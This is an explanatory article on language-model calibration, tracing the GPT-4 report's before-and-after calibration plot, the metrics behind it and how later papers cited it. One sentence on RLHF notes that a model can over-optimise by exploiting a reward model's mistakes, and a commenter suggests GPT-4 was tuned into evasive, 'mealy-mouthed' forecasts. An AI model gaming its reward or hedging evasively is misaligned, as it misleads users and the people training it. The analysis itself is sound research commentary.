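# The GPT-4 Calibration Plot: How Post-Training Changed the Model's Confidence

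## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the confidence given to a set of predictions matches the share that turn out right. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next, so anyone with access to the probabilities can compare them with how often the answers are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a widely cited pair of plots showing GPT-4's calibration before and after the training that turned it into an assistant.

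### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Developers train a base model only by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. To ask it an exam question, a researcher writes a text whose natural continuation is an answer.

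The questions often come from a benchmark called MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice exams. Random guessing gets 25% of the questions right. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the largest GPT-3 model got 43.9%. Three years later, the base version of GPT-4 got 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt.

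One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The researcher reads the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its answer. If a model puts 70% on B, 15% on A, 10% on D and 5% on C, it has answered B, correctly, with 70% confidence.

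Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model must see the answer options before anyone can expect calibrated probabilities. Without them, the model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. With lettered options, each answer is a single token.

### What post-training adds

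Post-training is the training done after next-token prediction to turn a base model into an assistant. OpenAI disclosed that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on GPT-4 but withheld the details. It had described the method a year earlier for InstructGPT, an assistant built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

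The work began with instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts of this kind, still by predicting the next token. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

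$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore an estimate of the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance.

Reinforcement learning came last. The model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximised was, in essence,

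$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is its probability under the instruction-tuned model that PPO started from. The second term penalises the model for drifting from that starting point. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model can otherwise over-optimise, raising its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

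A researcher can still read off the probabilities that the finished assistant computes for A, B, C and D. But the question can now be given either as plain text or inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the same models both ways, because the template itself might affect calibration.

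### The rain forecast and the diagonal

In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined calibration by way of rain. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. If it rained on about 30% of them in the long run, and the match holds at other percentages too, the forecaster is well calibrated. For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the same condition as

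$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns groups of predictions. A single day with a 30% forecast is wet or dry, and neither outcome refutes the forecast.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a looser condition, which requires only that the average forecast equal the overall share of rainy days. A forecaster can easily meet it by accident. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The average forecast and the overall share of rainy days are both 50%, but each forecast is off by 30 percentage points.

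A calibration plot, also known as a reliability diagram, tests the stricter condition. Exact confidences rarely repeat, so the researcher sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. Each bin becomes one point or bar, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, as when answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and a point above it means underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that these diagrams don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may be based on only a handful of cases.

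### Two error scores on ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average distance from the diagonal with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. Take ten invented answers from a model, with the confidence it gave to the option it chose:

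| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and both kinds of error increase ECE.

The Brier score needs no bins. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common for right-or-wrong outcomes, it is the mean squared distance between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

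$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, while a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors add up to 0.84 for the four answers at 0.9, 1.16 for the four at 0.7 and 0.52 for the two at 0.4. Dividing the total of 2.52 by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.252. That is poor, since a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would have scored 0.25.

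An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing which predictions went into it. Top-answer scoring, used in the table, counts only the option the model rates most likely. Four-option scoring counts all four, so each question supplies four predictions, one of them right. Suppose a model always puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others. Its top option is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the other three. Top-answer scoring gives an ECE of 0.27. Under four-option scoring, a quarter of the predictions have that gap of 0.27 between confidence and accuracy, and the rest have a gap of 0.09, because options given 1% are right 10% of the time. The same answers now give an ECE of 0.135, half as large.

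Scoring all four options also affects the shape of the plot. The four probabilities sum to one and one option in four is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both 25% for any model. An overconfident model's points therefore fall below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

Methods for measuring calibration vary between papers and sometimes within one, so the resulting numbers are not interchangeable. Kadavath and colleagues drew their plots from all the options but computed ECE from the top answer, using ten bins of equal count. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed ECE from all four options, using ten bins of equal width. Hendrycks and colleagues compared average confidence with accuracy in each subject, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points for GPT-3 without solved examples in the prompt.

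### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A calibrated model can be useless. Dawid describes a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Similarly, a model that puts 25% on each option of every MMLU question has an ECE of zero and answers no better than chance. For the ten answers above, of which six were right, a flat confidence of 0.6 would lower the ECE from 0.16 to zero. The Brier score would also improve, but only to 0.24. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticize ECE for this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

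What the flat forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

AUROC pairs each right answer with each wrong one and measures how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 4)/24, or 0.625.

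AUROC depends only on how a model's confidences rank its answers, so it can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who accepted only answers above 97% would never accept a mistake. But every answer it gives with 95% confidence is wrong. With ten equal-width bins, all its answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 97.4% and accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0.374. This kind of miscalibration is relatively harmless, because someone who has seen enough of the model's past answers can replace each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level.

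### Temperature

The simplest relabelling uses one number. Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Applied to the model that put 70% on B in the list question, it has this effect:

| Temperature | B | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 22.0% | 17.9% | 12.7% |

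A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and as it rises, each option's probability approaches 25%. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by moving probability towards the options that were already most likely. The ranking of options by probability within a question never changes, so B remains the answer and accuracy stays the same. The ranking of questions by confidence can change, however, so AUROC may shift a little.

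Guo and colleagues turned this into a correction method called temperature scaling. They chose the $T$ that maximized the likelihood of the correct answers in a held-out set, then applied it to new cases. This lowered the top-answer ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. A correction this simple works only where confidence is too high, or too low, by a similar factor throughout.

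### Three things called confidence

So far, confidence has meant the token probability, which is the probability the model gives to an answer letter. Researchers also use token probabilities for free-text answers. For example, they may show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True).

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, which may be a percentage or a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The model generates a stated 80% the same way it generates any other text, so the figure need not equal the probability that the softmax gives the answer. Users often have only stated confidence to rely on, because a chat window shows text but not probabilities.

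A researcher can measure confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. This requires neither logits nor asking the model how confident it is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) does this at temperature 1 and uses a second model to group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, this share approaches the letter's token probability as the number of samples grows, so a model that assigns B a probability of 70% will answer B in about 70 of 100 attempts. If the model reasons at length before choosing, its reasoning may differ between attempts. The probability of B at the end of one attempt can then be near 100% even though many other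 attempts end in A.

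## What OpenAI measured in GPT-4

OpenAI published the two calibration plots as Figure 8 of the GPT-4 report, in a section on the model's limitations. The other limitations in that section include invented facts, simple reasoning errors and ignorance of most events after September 2021. OpenAI also warns that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and may not double-check its work. It then describes the pre-trained model as "highly calibrated", meaning that its "predicted confidence in an answer generally matches the probability of being correct", but says that "after the post-training process, the calibration is reduced". The passage does not explain the change.

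The figure covers only the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to four answer letters. Although it comes straight after the remark about confident errors, it does not measure them. A confident error in a chat is a false statement in assured language, and the figure contains no data on what GPT-4 wrote about its own certainty. In the same section, OpenAI reports that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods, so post-training did not make the model less reliable across the board.

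### The two panels

The left panel, labelled "model=pre-train", shows the base model, and the right panel, labelled "model=ppo", shows the post-trained model on the same questions. In both, the axes run from 0 to 1 and a dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration.

According to the caption, the bins hold the model's "confidence (logprob) in each of the A/B/C/D choices", which is four-option scoring. A logprob is the logarithm of a probability, so a logprob of −0.36 corresponds to about 70%. The axis shows the ordinary probability. In the example of the list of numbers from 25 to 100, the model's 70% on B would count as a correct prediction, and its probabilities for the other three letters would count as incorrect predictions in lower bins.

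OpenAI printed an ECE on each panel: 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The average distance between confidence and accuracy, counting all four options, grew about tenfold, from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. These are the only numerical results in the figure, since OpenAI didn't publish the heights of the bars. OpenAI concludes in the caption that "post-training hurts calibration significantly", but it reports no significance test, so "significantly" presumably refers to the size of the change.

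OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the web post that announced the model, contains almost the same passage as the technical report, but it says calibration is reduced "through our current post-training process". The word "current" limits the claim to the process OpenAI was using in early 2023 and leaves open whether another process would avoid the loss. This claim is more careful than the technical report's and fits the evidence better. The figure compares two versions of one model on part of one benchmark, which is not enough to show that RLHF always damages calibration.

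### Accuracy before and after post-training

Calibration can get worse because a model gives more wrong answers with the same confidence as before, or because its confidence changes while its answers stay the same. Telling these apart requires both models' accuracy on the questions in the figure, which OpenAI did not report. OpenAI did report their scores on other questions, in an appendix that covers the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT, 15 Advanced Placement subjects and three sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

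Despite the near-tie, the two models' scores differed widely on some exams. After RLHF, the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% on AP Microeconomics and rose from 58.3% to 71.7% on AP Chemistry. The base model did better on 15 exams and the RLHF model on 13. In its announcement, OpenAI writes that RLHF makes exam performance worse without "active effort", but it mentions no similar effort to preserve calibration.

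OpenAI's exam method also differed from what the figure measures. On the exams, the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, while the figure uses the probabilities the model gave to the letters themselves. For answers given directly, post-training seems to have made GPT-4 somewhat less accurate. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI who had access to the base model asked for a single letter with no explanation. Across 14 medical datasets, the base model scored 3 to 5% higher than the released one.

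Six of those datasets are medical and biological subjects from MMLU, the benchmark in the figure. With five solved examples in the prompt, the simple average of the six scores is 89.9% for the base model and 87.0% for the released model. If the whole benchmark followed the same pattern, the released model would be right about three percentage points less often than the base model. That drop could explain a small part of the lost calibration, because a model becomes three points more overconfident if its accuracy falls by three points while its confidence stays the same.

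### From four options to one answer

The calibration error of 7.4 points covers the model's probabilities for all four answer options. The error on chosen answers alone may be about twice as large. OpenAI's report does not include this calculation, which assumes that the four probabilities sum to one.

Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the model's top option is right, and $c$ its average confidence in that option. If the model is overconfident, its top options are right less often than their probabilities imply, by $c - a$ on average. The other three options share the remaining probability, $1 - c$, but one of them is right on $1 - a$ of the questions. Together they are therefore right more often than their probabilities imply, again by $c - a$. Each question supplies four predictions, so the four-option ECE is

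$$\text{ECE}_4 = \frac{(c-a) + (c-a)}{4} = \frac{c-a}{2}$$

If the earlier model, which always gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the rest, were instead right 85% of the time, its top-answer ECE would be 0.12 and its four-option ECE would be 0.06.

The formula is exact when every top option has too much probability, every other option has too little, and the two kinds never share a bin. When they do share bins, some of the errors cancel, which lowers the four-option ECE. So if overconfidence accounts for all of the post-trained model's 0.074, the model's confidence in its chosen answers exceeded its accuracy by at least 14.8 percentage points. The same conversion gives 1.4 points for the base model's 0.007. This factor of two matters when comparing the figure with a study that used top-answer scoring.

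Because average confidence can't exceed 100%, the formula also implies that overconfidence alone can produce a four-option ECE of at most $(1-a)/2$ for a model with accuracy $a$. GPT-4's accuracy on all of MMLU was 86.4%, which gives a limit of 0.068. The reported error was 0.074, which a model that accurate could not reach through overconfidence alone, even if it put 100% on every answer it chose.

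The table shows what an ECE of 0.074 would require at different levels of accuracy. The last column covers the opposite case, where the model always gives its top option too little probability.

| Accuracy on the subset | Highest ECE from overconfidence alone | Average confidence needed if overconfident | Average confidence needed if underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.125 | 89.8% | 60.2% |
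| 80% | 0.100 | 94.8% | 65.2% |
| 83.5% | 0.083 | 98.3% | 68.7% |
| 86.4% | 0.068 | impossible | 71.6% |

The figure may still be correct, because the 86.4% belongs to the base model and covers the whole benchmark. If post-training lowered GPT-4's MMLU accuracy by about three points, as it did on the six medical and biological subjects, its accuracy would be near 83.5% and the ceiling would rise to 0.083. The model would need an average confidence of about 98% in its answers, which is extreme but possible. The questions in the figure may also have been harder than average. At 80% accuracy, an average confidence of about 95% would be enough.

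### Too extreme or too moderate

If the four probabilities sum to one, the right panel as a whole shows neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because average confidence and average accuracy are both 25%. Errors above the diagonal must then balance errors below it, so each side accounts for 0.037 of the total of 0.074. Some readers nevertheless take the panel as proof that post-training made GPT-4 overconfident, while one early commenter on social media called the post-trained model "generally under-confident".

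The probabilities can be too extreme or too moderate. In the example with 85% accuracy, they are too extreme, yet the bar for options given 1% stands 4 points above the diagonal. Those options were right 5% of the time, so the bar results from the same excessive confidence in the chosen answer. A bar above the diagonal is therefore not always a sign of underconfidence.

The panel's appearance is also a poor guide to its ECE, because the bars don't show how many predictions each one contains. A model as accurate as GPT-4 would probably have few predictions between the two extremes. With ten bins, the middle eight would take up most of the panel but contribute little to the ECE.

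The medical exams provide some independent evidence about confident answers. Nori and colleagues plotted the released GPT-4's calibration on practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination, using top-answer scoring. Its answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore slightly overconfident at this level. If its probabilities had been too moderate throughout, these answers would have been right more than 96% of the time.

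An excess of 3 points is also far smaller than the 14.8 points that overconfidence alone would require on the questions in Figure 8. The two numbers are compatible, because the first covers only very confident answers to medical questions and the second is an average over all levels of confidence on a different set of questions. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the post-trained model was too sure of everything. It may have been overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, which would also explain how the error could exceed the ceiling of 0.068.

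The early commenter could also be right in a more literal way. The errors balance only if the probabilities of the letters A to D add up to 100%, and OpenAI does not state whether it rescaled them. A chat model may put some of its probability on a reply that begins with a word such as "The". If the four letters added up to 90%, average confidence would be 22.5% against an average accuracy of 25%, and the model would be underconfident overall. The total would have to be only about 70% to explain the whole error of 0.074. A smaller shortfall could explain part of the error, and that part would reflect the style of the reply more than any misjudgement about the answer.

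Nori and colleagues guarded against such replies by adding 25 to the logit of each answer letter. This multiplies the weight of every letter by about 72 billion, which leaves almost no probability for other tokens but keeps the ratios between the letters the same.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

Anyone repeating the measurement has to fill in several details that OpenAI doesn't specify for Figure 8. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, followed the procedure in OpenAI's report to measure the confidence of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on MMLU. They filled in these details by giving the models no solved examples, setting the temperature to 0, reading the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, and rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one.

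The solved examples could matter a good deal, because Kadavath and colleagues found that including some in the prompt improves calibration. OpenAI used five in the test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but does not say whether it did the same for the calibration plots. It is also unclear whether the post-trained model received its questions as plain text or in a chat template. If OpenAI used plain text, it tested a chat model in a format unlike the conversations the model was trained for. If it used a template, the two panels differ in both prompts and training, and the prompts might explain some of the difference in calibration.

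OpenAI gives the temperatures, sample prompts and model version dates for the exams, but not for the calibration plot. For the plot, it presumably used the probabilities as the model computed them, at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would sharpen the distribution and could make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The exams used more than one version of the model, including one from December 2022 and another from 1 March 2023. Since OpenAI doesn't date the version in the plot, the model in the right panel may not be exactly the one it released in March 2023.

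OpenAI describes the questions only as "a subset of the MMLU dataset". Steyvers and colleagues report that the full test set has 14,042 questions. OpenAI does not say how many it used, how it chose them or how many predictions fell into each bin. The number of questions affects the ECE because chance variation pushes each bin off the diagonal, and every deviation adds to the total.

The base model's ECE of 0.007 suggests that OpenAI's subset contained at least several hundred questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to have a larger ECE on a small sample. With 1,000 questions, its ECE would be about 0.008 by chance, and with 100 it would be about 0.025. These rough estimates assume four predictions per question and ten bins of equal width, with 70% of the predictions in the lowest bin, 17.5% in the highest and the rest spread evenly over the other eight. Since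 chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.007, the base model's true error may have been even smaller. Chance error of this size cannot explain the post-trained model's 0.074, so the loss of calibration on these questions was real.

The most consequential omission is a plot for a version of GPT-4 that had received only instruction tuning. The label "ppo" shows that the model in the right panel had gone through reinforcement learning. The report mentions additional supervised training data, reinforcement learning from human feedback and an extra reward for handling harmful requests correctly. GPT-4 supplied that extra reward by classifying the model's replies, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. Any of these could have changed the answer probabilities, and comparing the first model with the last cannot separate their effects.

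OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, citing competition and safety. The sixth version of the report, dated 4 March 2024, still does not identify which stage of post-training damaged the calibration.

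## How the figure was cited

Researchers, forum users and speakers have cited GPT-4's calibration plot since March 2023, and papers were still citing it in September 2026. Many drew broader conclusions than the plot supports, arguing that base models are calibrated, that RLHF makes models overconfident, and that post-training in general harms calibration. One early reader expected, based on the plot, that hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, would be easy to fix.

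### Counting the citations

The total number of citations to the GPT-4 report is a poor measure of how often the calibration figure on page 12 was cited, because papers cite the report for many reasons. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, cites it once for the calibration result and again because it used GPT-4 to judge the outputs of the models it compared. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) cites it at one point to support a remark about AI in scientific discovery. *DiCal* (2026), which deals with the confidence of post-trained models, lists the report in its references, but a reference list doesn't show which result is being cited. Papers also list the report under different author names and years, including "OpenAI (2023)" and "OpenAI et al. (2024)".

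A small sample of citing papers is more informative. Ten searches of a full-text collection of research papers and five web searches, all in early December 2026, found nine papers with a sentence that cites the report for the calibration result. They date from July 2023 to September 2026, with at least two from each year. Two of the nine are the preprint and journal versions of the same work.

Five papers cite OpenAI alone for their claim. Three others also cite the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, and one also cites a 2023 paper by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues on the confidence of chat models.

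| Main claim | Papers | OpenAI alone | With Kadavath | With Tian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models are calibrated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RLHF harms calibration or causes overconfidence | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Post-training in general harms calibration | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The searches probably missed papers that describe the result in other words, so the sample shows what people used the figure to argue but not how many did so.

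It also leaves out people who made the same claims without the figure. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that handle both images and text, cites a different paper for the claim that fine-tuning reduces calibration. Lecture slides from Stanford cover the subject using work by Kadavath and Tian. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a pre-trained model "ends up being very calibrated" because it has to put a probability on everything. These ideas would have spread to some extent even if OpenAI had never published the plot.

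### The 2025 reprint

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reprinted both panels, with permission, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the plot was by then two and a half years old. They argued mathematically that next-word prediction should produce calibrated models, and cited the figure as evidence that it does.

Kalai and colleagues write that "empirical studies" show base models "are often found to be calibrated", but they cite only the reprinted figure. That figure comes from one study of one base model, which is too little to support "studies" or "often". The paper by Kadavath and colleagues would have been a natural second source, but Kalai and colleagues cite it only elsewhere, for a different point.

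Their caption also changes what the figure compares. OpenAI had described the right panel as the "post-trained" model, while the new caption describes the panels as before and after "reinforcement learning". The model in the right panel had gone through reinforcement learning, but also through other post-training, which the new caption leaves out. The new caption is more precise about the type of question, specifying that the possible responses were "simply A, B, C, or D".

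The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared online in *Nature* in April 2026. It states that pretrained models "empirically satisfy related forms of calibration", and cites both OpenAI and Kadavath. This describes the evidence better because it rests on a second source and because "related" allows for the difference between the calibration in the paper's theorem and the kind in the plot. The theorem uses a looser condition, based on the total probability of a set of likely texts rather than the match between confidence and accuracy at every level.

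### RLHF and overconfidence

More than half the papers in the sample blame RLHF in particular. The earliest is a July 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It states that RLHF "harmed" GPT-4's "calibration on question-answering", and discusses this under mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's outputs. *SuperHF* generalizes from GPT-4 to RLHF as a method, stating that it "can significantly hurt calibration". The word "can" makes this defensible, since one example shows that something is possible.

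*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* makes the stronger claim that RLHF-trained models "tend to exhibit overconfidence, potentially due to sharpened output distributions". OpenAI reported only a larger calibration error, not overconfidence or sharpening.

The evidence for overconfidence comes from the other paper cited in that sentence. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran a "quick experiment" on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. A temperature that high flattens the distribution, so the model's probabilities must have been too extreme. They found this unsurprising because, in their view, reinforcement learning tends to "collapse" a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward.

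When a paper cites both sources together, readers can easily mistake Anthropic's explanation for OpenAI's finding. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) credits both with showing that RLHF can miscalibrate models by "collapsing" their output distributions, but only the Anthropic paper, by Kadavath and colleagues, gives that explanation. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites only OpenAI but also describes the output of RLHF models as "skewed towards more likely answers".

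Even the more modest claim that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration goes beyond what the figure shows, because GPT-4 had other post-training as well. By November 2023 there was evidence that other post-training mattered. In the experiments of *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), RLHF did no significant further harm to the calibration of models that had already been instruction-tuned.

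### Post-training in general

OpenAI itself used the term "post-training", and papers that repeat it avoid blaming a single stage of training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that prior work "has shown" that post-training processes "harm this calibration", citing Tian and OpenAI among others. They still generalize from GPT-4 to language models as a group, but they rely on more than one source.

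Tian and colleagues had been more cautious in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report. Their abstract said that "some studies have suggested" that RLHF models have very poorly calibrated probabilities, and called this a "perceived weakness", which shows how unsettled the question seemed at the time. They then tested several chat models themselves, so later authors had some reason to cite them with a firmer verb than "suggested".

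In their position paper of September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves", and cite only the GPT-4 report. The figure can't show whether each method hurts calibration on its own, because OpenAI showed no version of GPT-4 with instruction tuning alone. The report also gives little support for the claim that accuracy improves, since GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF.

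The figure, published in 2023, is probably still cited because major developers have released few other before-and-after comparisons of their own. The same paper reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3. All nine include results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes a measurement of calibration. The paper calls the GPT-4 report a "notable earlier exception", and notes that its review is an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

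### Would calibration make hallucination easy to fix?

The most optimistic reading came in 2023 from the early social media commenter who called the post-trained model "generally under-confident". The commenter wrote that the graph was "a much bigger deal" than most people had realised, and predicted that the problem of models making things up would be "quite easy to solve", since users could ask a model for its confidence and ignore low-confidence answers. None of the nine papers makes this prediction.

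Discarding low-confidence answers can reduce mistakes. If a calibrated model gives 95% confidence to 600 answers and 50% to another 400, it will make about 230 mistakes. A user who discards every answer below 90% keeps 600 answers with about 30 mistakes, but loses about 200 correct ones. The method works well only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

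The figure also gives less reason for optimism than the commenter thought. The very small error was the base model's, while most people used the post-trained model. Both models chose from four supplied answers, which open questions don't provide. In the same month as the GPT-4 report, Nori and colleagues limited their own calibration test to multiple-choice questions for this reason, and described measuring the calibration of long-form text as "an open area of research". Finally, OpenAI plotted token probabilities, which are different from the confidence a model states when asked.

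The prediction has not come true so far. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination persists "even in state-of-the-art language models".

They also draw almost the opposite lesson from calibration. In their theory, a calibrated base model inevitably produces some falsehoods, for instance about facts that appear only once in its training data. They conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". On this view, some loss of calibration after post-training may be a side effect of making a model more truthful.

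Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, applied this idea to GPT-4 in a talk. He called the base model in OpenAI's report "very nicely calibrated" and said that post-training reduces hallucination "and also calibration". The plot supports only the claim about calibration. OpenAI's evidence on truthfulness comes from other tests, such as TruthfulQA. The plot covers only the letters A to D, with no option for "I don't know", so it can't show whether post-training made GPT-4 more likely to give that answer.

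### From exam questions to forecasts

Because weather forecasters and prediction markets use similar plots, some readers applied the result to forecasting. Soon after GPT-4's release, one forum user wrote that, at a glance, the figure seemed to show post-training had made the model "a much, much worse forecaster".

In November 2023, dynomight tested GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold and found its stated probabilities overconfident (*Are language models good at making predictions?*, 2023). In the comments on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that chat models are poorly calibrated, whereas base models "in some cases" have "perfect calibration". Dynomight asked for a source, and another reader linked to OpenAI's announcement. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then linked to the page of the technical report with the plot and described GPT-4 after RLHF as "badly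 de-calibrated".

Gwern also noted that a study that had entered GPT-4 in a real forecasting tournament did not cite "the de-calibration result". Many of GPT-4's forecasts in that study were near 60%, and Gwern thought the model looked as if its developers had tuned it to be "mealy-mouthed". The same discussion thus linked the figure to both overconfident and overly cautious forecasts, which suggests that the plot can explain little about either.

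Another commenter, Sune, raised the more basic objection that a base model may assign well-calibrated probabilities to the next token without writing well-calibrated percentages. When it completes a sentence such as "the chance of this is", it imitates the numbers people write, and those may be badly calibrated. Dynomight had at first found the link between token probabilities and forecasts intuitive, but replied that Sune had "100% convinced" them.

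### Errors in transmission

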